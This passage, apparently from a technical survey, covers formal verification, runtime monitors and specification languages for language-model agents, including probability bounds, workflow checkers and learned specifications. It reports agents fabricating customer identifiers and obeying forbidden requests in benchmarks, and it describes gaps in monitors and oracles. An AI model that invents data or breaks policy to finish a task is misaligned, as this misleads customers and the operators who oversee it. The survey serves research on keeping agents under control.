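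These thresholds are far from one in a thousand. To certify that limit, BEAVER would have to leave at most 0.1 percent of the probability unresolved or in violation. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the bounds was about 25 percentage points on secure code and 22 on toxicity, even though responses had at most 32 tokens. Reducing the tolerance tenfold took five to seven times as many runs and still left gaps of 15 and 18 points. Restricting the model to its likelier tokens, as many deployed systems do, reduced the gaps to 1.1 and 3.6 points. Refuting the limit is much easier, since it only requires finding violations with a total probability of 0.1 percent.

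The bounds also assume that the model's probabilities are fixed. In practice, the probabilities vary slightly between runs of the software, and two runs with identical settings categorize 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts differently.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant only for refutation. It searches the same kind of tree but prioritizes branches where the model's internal values resemble those for known harmful responses. A poor choice of branches can't make the result wrong, because the program adds up only the probabilities of harmful responses it has found. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it proved that the probability of harm was at least 6 in 10 million, while sampling with the same budget gave an upper limit of 4.9 percent. These bounds are too far apart to show whether the probability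 is below one in a thousand.

This method can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt but never that it is safe. Suresh and colleagues reimplemented it and compared it with BEAVER in four tests of 50 prompts each. In total, the reimplemented method certified 51 prompts as risky, and BEAVER certified 92.

### Did the class of properties widen?

The first version of *BEAVER*, from December 2025, accepted only safety properties, so the program could cut off a branch at its first violation. The current version accepts any property that a deterministic program can decide from a single complete response.

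One addition is valid XML. The first version would have cut off unfinished documents that could still become valid. The current version waits for the end of the response and cuts a branch early only if the property permits it. The file-listing rule permits this because no later text can remove an `rm`. Cutting off `rm` and `chmod` immediately would take five runs of the model instead of eight and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

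A comparison between Ana and Ben is still outside this class, but the company can run BEAVER once for each of them. If the runs give a lower bound of 0.7 on Ana's chance of a refund and an upper bound of 0.5 on Ben's, then Ana's chance is at least 0.2 higher.

### Probabilities in temporal logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express a limit on probability as a formula. For example, P<0.001(*eventually* leak) is true if the probability of ever reaching a leak is below one in a thousand.

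Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb check such formulas on text generation in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). They model generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each state is the text so far, together with a score such as a count of gendered words. To limit the number of states, they add next tokens in order of probability, stopping when the probabilities add up to a threshold α or when they have k tokens. The remaining probability at each step goes to a terminal state. A standard model checker then computes the probability that the property holds.

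In one test, two Gemma models were given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*. The probability that the text would closely match the original after five more tokens was 33 percent for the larger model and 6 percent for the smaller. The chains grow quickly. A gender test on Mistral-7B, also with five tokens, produced a chain with about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours.

The results are exact for the shortened chain but not for the model. With α = 0.8, each step can discard up to 20 percent of the probability, or more if the limit of k tokens applies first, so only a third of the probability may be left after five steps. For "eventually" formulas, the result is a lower bound on the true probability, as long as the terminal states don't count as reaching the event. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because shortening the chain removes more from a model that spreads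 its probability over many tokens.

A readability test used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, which can leave as little as 0.6 percent of the probability. The reported chance that Gemma-2B's text stayed readable throughout was 1.6 percent, but this may be due more to the discarded probability than to the text itself. Checking each formula once with the terminal states counted as failures and once with them counted as successes would give a lower and an upper bound, which BEAVER also provides.

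### What an oracle leaves out

"Do not deceive customers" raises a different problem. Suppose the agent writes "your refund is on its way". This is true if the payment has gone through, but a lie if the payment failed and the agent saw the error message. The text is the same in both cases, so no set of texts can separate them.

Adding tool calls to the run helps with this lie, because the specification can require a successful payment before the sentence. It doesn't help with a misleading selection of true statements, where the deception depends on what the customer will conclude. "Do no harm" depends on events after the run has ended. Whether an agent stays "within the authorised scope" depends on what the person who authorised it intended, which the log may not show.

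Researchers replace such requirements with an oracle. Nazeri and colleagues suggest a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators. Any proof is then about the oracle's judgments rather than the original requirement. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge this for their toxicity test, in which a classifier called Detoxify judges the responses. Responses that Detoxify misclassifies fall outside the guarantee. They add that a looser detector would weaken the property being certified but not the certificate itself.

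The result depends on the oracle's settings. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Each certificate is correct for its own threshold, but the calculation can't determine which threshold matches what people mean by "toxic".

Even the privacy oracle, which looks for any of 3,294 known email addresses, is only an approximate test for leaks. The prompt includes five names with their addresses from the same domain, so a model can guess the next address from the pattern, and the oracle counts this as a leak. It would presumably miss a memorised address written out with "at" and "dot".

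The method of Nazeri and colleagues also requires that a response with a harmful beginning remain harmful whatever follows. A list of banned words guarantees this, but a classifier or a moderator may change the verdict when a response quotes an insult and then condemns it. Suresh and colleagues meet the requirement by defining a response as toxic if any initial part of it reaches the threshold. Early cuts are then sound, but a quoted insult counts as a violation even if the response goes on to condemn it.

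### Specifying harm with a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose specifying a system's effects instead of its outputs. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in systems whose failures could be catastrophic. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

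Seshia, who co-wrote that proposal, had earlier applied the minimum-distance rule for cars, in a small example, to an automatic braking system that detects obstacles with a neural network. He and two colleagues used a simulator to see which of the network's mistakes mattered. One misclassified image was of no concern and another was a real hazard, but an oracle that judged only the network's labels would have counted both as errors. The search found failures and didn't prove that there were no others, but the example shows how a world model can connect an output with harm.

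In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has symbolic rules for biology or society complete enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson doubts AI will make such models possible in time to help. He also points out that checking a guarantee about a physical machine requires somebody to keep inspecting the machine, as well as checking the work on paper.

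The proof about the car in a crosswind is a small example of the problem, because the modeled car can turn more sharply than any real car.

The framework's proofs are explicitly relative to the world model. One reply to Dickson is that the model can be cautious instead of exact. It can allow for any change in the wind up to some limit without predicting the wind, and the operator can stop the car if a measurement exceeds that limit. This works when cautious limits still leave the system something useful to do. For the effects of a conversation on a person, limits wide enough to be trustworthy would probably include harm as a possible result of almost any sentence, so the verifier could approve almost nothing the system might say.

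Even with a perfect world model, somebody would still have to write the specification. "No collision" is a single inequality, but to specify "no harm to the customer", somebody has to decide whether a justified refusal counts as harm if it leaves the customer unable to pay the rent.

The 2026 work on probability bounds for language models hasn't closed this gap. Nazeri and colleagues apply an oracle to text and don't use a world model, although one of them, Alessandro Abate, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

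Dickson's objection is weakest where the relevant world already consists of symbols. For refunds, that world is mostly a ledger, and "no money leaves an account without the owner's confirmation" refers to entries that a program can read. But the ledger doesn't record whether the confirmation came from the owner or from somebody who had stolen the owner's password.

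## How much of what language models and agents must do has been written this way?

A specification for a language model can describe the text it produces or, if the model works as an agent, the tool calls it makes. Text has an alphabet of tens of thousands of tokens, and the same statement can be worded in many ways. An agent has far fewer tools (the airline agent in *τ²-Bench* has 16), and a program can recognise a call to any of them without interpreting English. Agents also move money through tool calls. Most recent work therefore specifies tool calls rather than text.

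A program can check tool calls before deployment by examining the workflow, the set of steps and branches that a developer has fixed in advance, and proving that no path through it breaks a rule. During a run, a monitor can check each call before it executes. Neither method proves anything about the network. The workflow proof covers any choice the network might make at a branch, and the monitor blocks a forbidden call regardless of why the network proposed it.

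### Regular expressions for text

*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2023) describes ReLM, a system for querying a language model with regular expressions. To test whether a model has memorised web addresses, a user writes an expression for "https://www." followed by the characters an address may contain. ReLM turns the expression into an automaton over characters and then into one over the model's tokens. The second step is needed because the same address can be split into tokens in several ways. ReLM then follows the automaton's transitions, using the model's probabilities to find the most likely matches first. On GPT-2, a model from 2019, it found working addresses up to 15 times as fast as random sampling. Other queries tested for gender bias, toxic language and the ability to complete a passage.

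Such a query describes forbidden texts, so each match is a counterexample to the claim that the model never writes any of them. But a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so a match almost always exists. The order and probability of the matches are more informative.

Later tools use automata to control the output instead of querying it. In constrained decoding, a program removes every next token that would make the output invalid. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such tools, Guidance and Outlines, which compile grammars or data-format descriptions into lists of permitted tokens. The output is then well formed whatever the network has learned, whereas BEAVER, from the previous section, leaves the model unconstrained.

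These tools can, for the most part, specify only the form of text. For example, a regular expression can require ten digits where a phone number belongs, but it can't require that the number be the customer's.

### Proving a workflow safe in advance

Agentproof deals with tool calls. It turns workflows written in four common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) into graphs. The nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which step may come next. To check a rule, the program pairs the nodes with the states of the rule's automaton and searches for a pair that breaks the rule. This is the product construction from the inclusion check. L* isn't needed because the developer has already written the graph.

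Rules have one of seven forms, where a and b stand for tools, actions, decisions or tags:

| Form | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| `G !a` | a never occurs | 2 |
| `a -> F b` | After a, b must occur before a occurs again | 3 |
| `a U b` | Every event is an a until b occurs | 3 |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | After a, b must occur within k steps | k + 2 |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | After a, b and then c must occur before a occurs again | n + 1 for n events |
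| `(A) AND (B)` | Both rules hold | States of A × states of B |
| `(A) OR (B)` | At least one rule holds | States of A × states of B |

In ordinary temporal logic, F means "eventually", so the second form looks like the response pattern, "b eventually follows every a". Because a monitor can't enforce that pattern, Xavier and colleagues replace it with a safety property, "b before a repeats". The automaton is idle until a occurs, then waits for b. It returns to idle if b occurs, and moves to *violated* if another a occurs first.

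The new rule is neither stricter nor looser than the old one, as logins and logouts show:

| Run | A logout eventually follows every login | A logout comes before the next login |
|---|---|---|
| login | reject | accept |
| login login logout | accept | reject |
| login logout login | reject | accept |

The difference matters for one of the paper's own policies, "deploy requires approval", whose formula is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. Approval normally comes before deployment, but this formula accepts a run with one deployment and no approval, and it rejects two approvals followed by two deployments.

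The grammar has no direct form for "deploy only after approval" or "refund only after an identity check", because it can't negate a name or refer to the past. A developer could tag every event except refunds as "other" and write `other U check`. That gives the three-state "once ever" automaton from the identity example, applied to refunds only, but a logout can't cancel the confirmation. Agentproof checks human approval separately, by deleting all the human steps from the graph and testing whether a path still leads to a sensitive tool. In LangGraph, it identifies human steps by looking for the word "human" in their names, so it can mistake an approval step for a model's step if the name lacks that word.

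Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the results show what the program can detect and not how common the mistakes are. Five workflows had structural defects:

- Two contained a step with no way out. In one of these, emails of normal priority reached a drafting step that led nowhere, so the agent never sent a reply.
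- One had agents taking turns forever, with no path to the end.
- One had the wrong kind of edge after a branch.
- One had a tool step that declared no tools.

Ten workflows also lacked a human approval step. The reported precision for this check is 75 percent with one false alarm, which implies three clear faults. The researchers considered the other six cases arguable. A brainstorming agent, for example, may not need approval, and the graph doesn't show whether it does.

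The researchers also wrote 15 temporal policies, all of which fit the seven forms. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence because they also designed the language. The searches were tiny, with at most 24 pairs, and they found one violation that ten random runs of the workflow had missed.

The method depends on how much the developer has limited which tools an agent may call at each step. If the agent may call any of its tools at any step, its graph allows every sequence of calls, so the check reports a violation of every rule that forbids a sequence.

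### Policies about data

Agents that choose their tools freely need a monitor, and many of their rules concern data. The system of Kamath and colleagues, Agent-C, has a specification language that can refer to a call's arguments, to the results of earlier calls and to the current contents of the database. Its main predicates are *Before*, *After*, *Seq* (one call and then another), *Forall* and *Exists*. One policy reads:

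```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

The agent must open a file before reading it. "True" means that the rule applies to every file. As with the reservation rule in *Soteria*, a DFA for n files would need 2ⁿ + 1 states. Agent-C avoids the automaton by translating the policy into first-order logic: for every moment when the agent reads a file, there is an earlier moment when it opened that file.

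Suppose the agent has opened a.txt and now proposes to read b.txt. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of the run and passes the record and the policy to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Z3 finds no continuation of the run that satisfies the policy, because no later action can make the opening of b.txt come before the read. Agent-C therefore rejects the call. If the model is open-weight, Agent-C can go back a few tokens and change a single argument, but it has to ask a commercial model for a whole new call.

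If the agent is required to close every file it opens, Z3 still allows it to open one, since it may close the file later. If the agent tries to finish without closing the file, the run ends with an error. The guarantee of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

No solver can decide every first-order formula. Agent-C executes a call only if Z3 finds a compliant continuation, so it blocks the call when Z3 can't decide the formula. This prevents the agent from completing some tasks but doesn't let a violation through.

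Kamath and colleagues tested two frontier models of 2025 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, and on 34 tasks of their own in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Without Agent-C, the share of runs that complied with the policies varied widely:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
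| Retail, forbidden requests (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, forbidden requests (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |

The averages of these rows, weighted by the number of tasks, match the overall figures given in an earlier section, 77.4 percent for Claude and 83.7 percent for GPT-5. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the forbidden requests. With Agent-C, every figure rises to 100 percent because the program never executes a call that its formulas forbid. These figures measure compliance with the formulas, including any that don't quite match the English rules, such as the one for gift cards.

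The share of tasks completed correctly and within the rules also rose slightly. For Claude, it went from 76.5 to 80.5 percent on retail tasks and from 42.0 to 43.5 percent on airline tasks.

### Rules and contracts

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, has a simpler language. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to test and an action to take. For the customer-service agent, a rule could make the program stop the call when the model proposes a refund and no confirmation is on record. The condition concerns the current context, so if a rule depends on the past, something has to keep the relevant facts in that context, whereas an automaton's state keeps them automatically.

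Kamath and colleagues also wrote the τ-bench policies as AgentSpec rules. Across three open-weight models, compliance averaged 82 percent with these rules and 38 percent without any. The rules failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights, for example. Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec rules can't refer to the state of the tools, which would explain some of the failures. But AgentSpec is a rival to their own system, and its developers might have written better rules.

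*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, from September 2026, keeps finite automata and uses the results of tests on the data as the alphabet. Its system, ContrAgent, runs a fixed list of yes-or-no tests on every action, such as "this is a refund", "the amount is at most 50 dollars" and "the agent has made at most three refunds". Each combination of answers is one symbol, so m tests give at most 2ᵐ symbols, however many amounts and customers exist. The requirements are LTLf formulas over these tests, and a compiler turns each formula into a DFA.

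Because the tests can count, this approach can express rules that aren't regular over tool names. Suppose one test checks that approvals minus refunds is at least 0. The rule "refunds never outnumber approvals" then becomes "always" followed by that test, and its automaton has two states. A monitor can still check the rule fully, because it runs the test at every step. But a verifier that works in advance also needs a model of the counter, because the automaton no longer shows which sequences of actions make the test fail.

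ContrAgent's contracts have two parts, an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the verdict shows that the fault wasn't the agent's. The same automaton can block calls during a run and grade a finished log. During the run it blocks only irreparable violations, and at the end it also counts obligations that the agent never fulfilled. The paper reports that ContrAgent is competitive with language models acting as judges on four benchmarks, and much faster. Two of its three authors work for the company Sponsio Labs.

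### What the benchmarks ask for

These languages are useful only if somebody has stated a requirement precisely enough to translate. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked for such requirements in 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents:

| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | Total |
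|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Only 7 of the 80 benchmarks state requirements that a program could check. A benchmark in the first row might require the agent to refuse to forge a passport, even though the agent's instructions don't include putting safety before the user's request. In a benchmark in the second row, the instructions forbid fulfilling "anything unsafe" but don't explain what is unsafe.

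Hong and colleagues first planned to work out the missing rules from the benchmarks' test cases, but the cases contradicted each other. In a benchmark for sales agents, one task requires the agent to refuse to say whether a lead is qualified, because answering would breach privacy. Another requires it to answer almost the same question, so no rule fits both tasks without changes to the benchmark.

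These counts cover what researchers test and may be weak evidence of what companies require. A company that lets an agent issue refunds probably has a written refund policy, even if no benchmark includes it.

In a second count, Hong and colleagues went through three sets of requirements sentence by sentence and checked whether ordinary program code could enforce each one. It could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in the airline part of *τ²-Bench*, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records, for a total of 93 of 126, or 74 percent. The medical benchmark had no set of requirements, so the researchers had language models generate one. Without that set, the share is 86 percent. Neither figure applies to the 80 benchmarks as a whole, because the other two sets come from the few benchmarks that already had checkable rules.

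For about two thirds of the 93 enforceable requirements, checking a call's arguments before it runs is enough. Only five needed temporal logic or a method that tracks where information flows. These counts don't show how many requirements depend on the order of actions, because Hong and colleagues sorted requirements by the mechanism that enforces them. For example, "Get the user's confirmation before cancelling a ticket" is a rule about order, but they count it under "user confirmation".

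Sorted by the kind of language they need, the study's examples look like this:

| Requirement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use no other tool until the identity check succeeds | Regular | Three states, with separate symbols for success and failure |
| Get confirmation before cancelling a ticket | Regular | Three states |
| Show a fixed summary after a cancellation | Regular | Only the next message matters |
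| Ask for the user's details before the trip details | Regular, but hard to observe | No tool call shows what the agent has asked |
| Cancel a ticket only for its owner | Data-dependent | Compares an argument with the database |
| Don't cancel a flight that is already partly flown | Data-dependent | Depends on the database |
| Get approval for refunds above 50 dollars | Data-dependent | Regular once "above 50" has its own symbol |
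| Keep other passengers' data away from the agent | Data-dependent | A program must track where data came from |
| Offer compensation only if the user explicitly asks | Not formalisable as written | "Explicitly" needs interpretation |
| Give no information that didn't come from the user or a tool | Not formalisable as written | A program would have to judge what a sentence claims |
| Stay neutral and avoid medical judgments | Not formalisable as written | Depends on tone and meaning |
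| Refuse anything unsafe | Not formalisable as written | Nobody has defined "unsafe" |

Hong and colleagues class the rule about trip details as unenforceable, although its automaton is as small as the others. The rule lacks a labelling function that recognises the two questions in a conversation. They suggest splitting the work between two agents in sequence, so that a program could detect the order of the questions.

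One way to make the compensation rule checkable is to block the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is easy to enforce but quite different from the old one. A customer who writes "I want my money back" gets no compensation, and the agent may still offer compensation in its text without calling the tools.

The ownership check has a weakness too. In the original benchmark, the cancellation tool takes only a ticket number. Hong and colleagues added a user ID, which the agent fills in and the program compares with the ticket owner's ID. An agent that enters the owner's ID passes this check no matter who the customer is, unless another rule ties the ID to a successful identity check.

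In tests without these checks, 20 to 78 percent of tasks contained at least one violation that a program could have prevented, even though the agents had the rules in their instructions. With the checks, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59 to 72 percent on the in-car tasks and from 68 to 70 percent on the airline tasks, though the airline difference could easily be chance.

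### Blocking violations and completing tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In some versions, a verifier examined each proposed action and could reject it. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went ahead anyway. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1 percent of the proposals that broke the rules, but at most 0.6 percent of the tasks ended correctly without a violation. That share was below 5 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and method.

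The agents without a verifier did no better, at 0 to 2.6 percent, so blocking didn't cause the low figures. If one ignores violations, runs whose only problem was a rejection by the verifier reached the right result almost as often as runs without any problems, 18.7 percent compared with 21.3 percent. Runs that also contained an error from the environment, such as an invalid tool call, reached it only 7.7 percent of the time. Dantas and colleagues call the trade-off between blocking and safe completion the most consequential finding in their survey, but add that it rests on this one study and needs replication.

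The study provides little evidence about formal specifications because it didn't use any. Its verifier was the same language model as the agent, prompted to check the action. In one version, the prompt also listed the rules. The verifier judged each turn separately, kept no record of the run's state, and sometimes confused tools that identify a customer with tools that change data. The versions with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, while Agentproof's automata process 1,000 events in 4 milliseconds.

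The most common violation was a made-up identifier. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The benchmark accepted this, and the agent completed the task. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. That is hard to reconcile with a verifier that blocked 94.1 percent of bad proposals, unless the verifier and the audit counted different things. The three-rejection limit can't explain the discrepancy, because only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that limit.

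A short formal specification could have ruled out the most frequent failure in the study by requiring every identifier in a call to come from the customer or an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose such a check but didn't test it. The requirement depends on data, but a monitor for one identifier needs only three states: *not seen*, *seen* and *violated*.

Even then, the agent would have to ask the customer for the missing details and finish the task, which a safety property can't require.

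Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that even a small model can complete tasks while following exact rules. On the same retail tasks, Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model Sah and colleagues used, completed 11.3 percent correctly and within the rules by itself and 42.1 percent with Agent-C. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different models to play the customer and Agent-C's formulas may not count every invented identifier as a violation. But the comparison shows that an agent can still complete many tasks when rule violations are blocked.

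Task completion needs its own specification. On the airline tasks, Claude with Agent-C never broke a rule but still failed more than half the time. The benchmark can detect these failures because somebody recorded the correct final database state for each task. A company has no such record for a request that a customer hasn't made yet.

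## Can specifications be translated from English or learned from examples?

The developers of most of these systems wrote their formulas by hand, but few customer-service departments have the skill to do this. A language model can instead translate a written policy into a formula, or a program can infer the rule from examples of what the agent should and shouldn't do. Either way, someone still has to check whether the result is the rule the company wants.

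### Translating a sentence piece by piece

nl2spec, which Cosler, Hahn and colleagues presented in 2023, asks a language model for a temporal-logic formula and for a list that pairs phrases of the sentence with parts of the formula. The user can change, delete or add pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again using the corrected list.

Suppose the sentence is "After a logout, make no refund until the next login", and the model returns these pairs:

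| Phrase | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| "make no refund" | not refund |
| "until the next login" | not refund until login |
| "after a logout" | always (logout → ...) |

The whole formula is "always (logout → (not refund until login))". Its mistake is easy to miss, because *until* requires the login to happen, so an agent that logs out at the end of the day and stops violates the formula. The user can correct the second pair to "(not refund until login) or always not refund" without changing the others. The list helps users locate the mistake only if they know what *until* means.

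Dantas and colleagues describe several related systems. NL2LTL chooses from a list of templates similar to the pattern catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues. A 2025 method called hierarchical semantic decomposition divides a complex requirement into simpler ones before translating it. Other systems translate into signal temporal logic, which describes continuous quantities such as speed and distance.

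### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

A parser can check whether a formula is well-formed, but checking its meaning takes a reference formula or a person who knows what the English sentence was supposed to mean. According to Dantas and colleagues, leading models produce well-formed LTL more than 90 percent of the time. On a test set of only 36 sentences, the formulas from nl2spec had the right meaning in 44.4 to 86.11 percent of cases, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

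The most quoted figures concern the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes problems for planning programs. Dantas and colleagues report in their abstract that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into PDDL are semantically correct. Both figures come from a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems, presented in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no training on the task. The higher figure, as Dantas and colleagues report it, is for the best model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data.

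Zuo and colleagues found that a parser could read 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's outputs and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent described the problem in the text. So about seven in ten outputs led to a working plan for a different problem.

To compare meanings, their program turns each PDDL problem into a graph of objects and facts, then adds every fact that the goal implies. For example, suppose there are only two blocks, and the goal is to have block a on block b and b on the table. Nothing can then be on top of a, so adding that condition to the goal doesn't change its meaning. Two problems are equivalent if their completed graphs are identical except for the names of the objects.

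The 24.8 percent is a poor estimate of how accurately a model would translate a safety rule. A PDDL problem lists an initial situation and a goal, and more than half of the benchmark's block-stacking problems contain 41 to 60 facts, while the identity rule is one sentence. A model that got each of 50 facts right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole problem right only 22 percent of the time. But the benchmark is easier in one respect, because it supplies all the vocabulary and action definitions, which a company's policy doesn't.

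We also can't infer much about current models from the figure, and newer work on planning languages partly measures other things. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium covers only three planning domains and takes their definitions as given. Its own benchmark makes the model work out the conditions and effects of actions, then executes the resulting plan in a simulated environment. This is a good test for a plan but would be a weak one for a prohibition, because one successful run doesn't show which other runs the specification allows. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses Planetarium's check on sets of ten problems, but in domains the check doesn't support, such as logistics, it can compare only the structure of the files.

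GPT-5 is the newest model in the translation studies that Dantas and colleagues discuss. In one study, it translated plans and requirements into input for a model checker and scored 96.3 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall when judging whether plans conformed. The study did not verify that the translated plans had the right meaning.

### Safety rules written by models

Two tests are closer to the rules an agent needs. In the first, from *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules in the paper's trigger-and-condition language. For household robots, the rules had a precision of 95.56 percent, meaning that about 96 of every 100 cases they flagged were hazardous. Their recall was 70.96 percent, meaning that they missed about 29 of every 100 hazardous cases.

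For a safety rule, missed cases matter more than false alarms. A false alarm may cause a delay or an unnecessary question to the user, while a miss lets the hazardous action through. Rules with low recall are too weak, because a verifier could prove that a robot obeys all of them without ruling out the hazards they omit. The hand-written rules in the same paper stopped every hazardous action in the household tests.

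The o1 rules also identified 87.26 percent of risky code. In the driving tests, they prevented self-driving cars from breaking the law in 5 of 8 scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented every violation. Wang and colleagues intend users to review generated rules before approving them, but a reviewer can spot a strange condition more easily than a missing rule. A recall of 71 percent suggests that missing or overly narrow rules are the main problem.

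The second test looks more encouraging. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the English retail policy and had it write the formulas for Agent-C. On the ordinary retail tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-8B got identical results with these formulas and the hand-written ones, including 100 percent compliance. The two sets of formulas differed, and Claude's tended to include extra checks that the formulas for other tools already covered.

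The test would miss many kinds of mistake, though. The customers weren't trying to get anything forbidden, so a formula could omit a condition without any run revealing it. The retail tasks with forbidden requests would have been a better test. The 100 percent is informative only if the runs were graded against the hand-written formulas, because Agent-C always enforces whatever formulas it has.

### Asking the user

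Some systems ask the user about ambiguities instead of guessing. Dantas and colleagues mention one, ClarifySTL (2026), which does this while translating requirements into signal temporal logic. They also report that systems that consult the user still make errors on new or ambiguous requirements.

The identity rule shows what good questions can achieve. The sentence fits 28 three-state automata, and five yes-or-no questions distinguish them all:

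1. May the agent read a record before confirming an identity?
2. May it approve a request before then?
3. May it make a refund before then?
4. Does it need a new confirmation after a logout?
5. Does it need a new confirmation for every task?

Telling the 28 automata apart takes at least five questions, because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 combinations. But these five work only because the list of automata already exists. None of them would reveal that the order must belong to the confirmed customer, a condition that Kamath and colleagues had to add to the English themselves.

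### Learning from answers and labelled runs

A person can also be asked about a run, such as whether the agent is allowed to confirm, log out and then read. Someone who answers such questions acts as the teacher in L*, the learning algorithm behind property-directed verification. L* needs more answers because it doesn't start from a list of candidates. Its finished table for the "once per session" version of the rule contains 29 different runs. If the rule is a safety property, the 12 runs that continue after a violation are forbidden automatically, so the person only has to judge the other 17.

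The person also has to answer the equivalence query by judging whether a proposed automaton is exactly right. Few people can tell by looking at the automaton. A program can show them sample runs from it, but they may approve it before an important run comes up. A single wrong answer can also give the automaton extra states.

If nobody is available to answer questions, a program can learn a specification from runs already labelled good or bad. One approach builds a tree-shaped automaton with a state for every initial part of every run, then merges states to make it smaller. It rejects a merge if a good run and a bad run would end in the same state. The merged automaton also classifies runs that weren't among the examples.

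Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, instead learn formulas from examples of good and bad runs. They look for a formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on (size is the number of different subformulas). For each size, their program writes constraints that describe every possible formula and its truth value at each position of each example. A solver then searches for a formula that is true of all the good runs and false of all the bad ones, so the first one found is as small as possible. For larger samples, they combine several small formulas in a decision tree. The examples in their paper are infinite runs, but the same idea also works for finite ones.

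Suppose the good runs are "confirm read" and "confirm refund", and the bad runs are "read" and "refund confirm". The smallest formula that fits is "confirm", which means the first action must be a confirmation. If somebody adds the good run "logout confirm read", the program has to search up to size 3, where it can find "logout or confirm". This formula fits all five examples, but it also accepts "logout read", which the company would forbid. The program's answer is still correct for the examples it was given, because none of them covered that case.

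### Why good runs are not enough

Bad runs are often scarce. A company has plenty of records of ordinary work, and perhaps no examples of violations that nobody has committed yet. Suppose it has only these five good runs:

- confirm read
- confirm read logout
- confirm refund
- confirm approve refund
- confirm read refund logout

Both "once ever" and "once per session" accept all five runs, but only "once ever" accepts "confirm logout read". If the company means "once per session", more good runs can't rule out "once ever", because it accepts every run that "once per session" accepts. One bad run, such as "confirm logout read", would rule it out.

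Many other automata also fit, including one that accepts only these five runs and one with a single state that accepts every run. Choosing the smallest automaton would therefore give a specification that forbids nothing. Merging states would give the same result, because without bad runs there is never a reason to reject a merge.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can be certain to settle on the right answer for every regular language from good runs alone. This is true even if the learner eventually sees every good run and may change its guess after each one.

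In the proof, we use the learner's guesses to choose which sessions to show it. Suppose a session consists of a login, some reads and a logout, and the company may or may not limit the number of reads. We first show the learner only sessions with at most one read. If it can learn the rule "at most one read", it must eventually guess it. We then add sessions with two reads until it guesses "at most two", and continue with three, four and so on. The learner is eventually shown sessions with every number of reads, as it would be if there were no limit, but it changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles on "no limit". If it instead settled on "no limit" while the sessions still had at most, say, five reads, it would fail to learn the rule "at most five".

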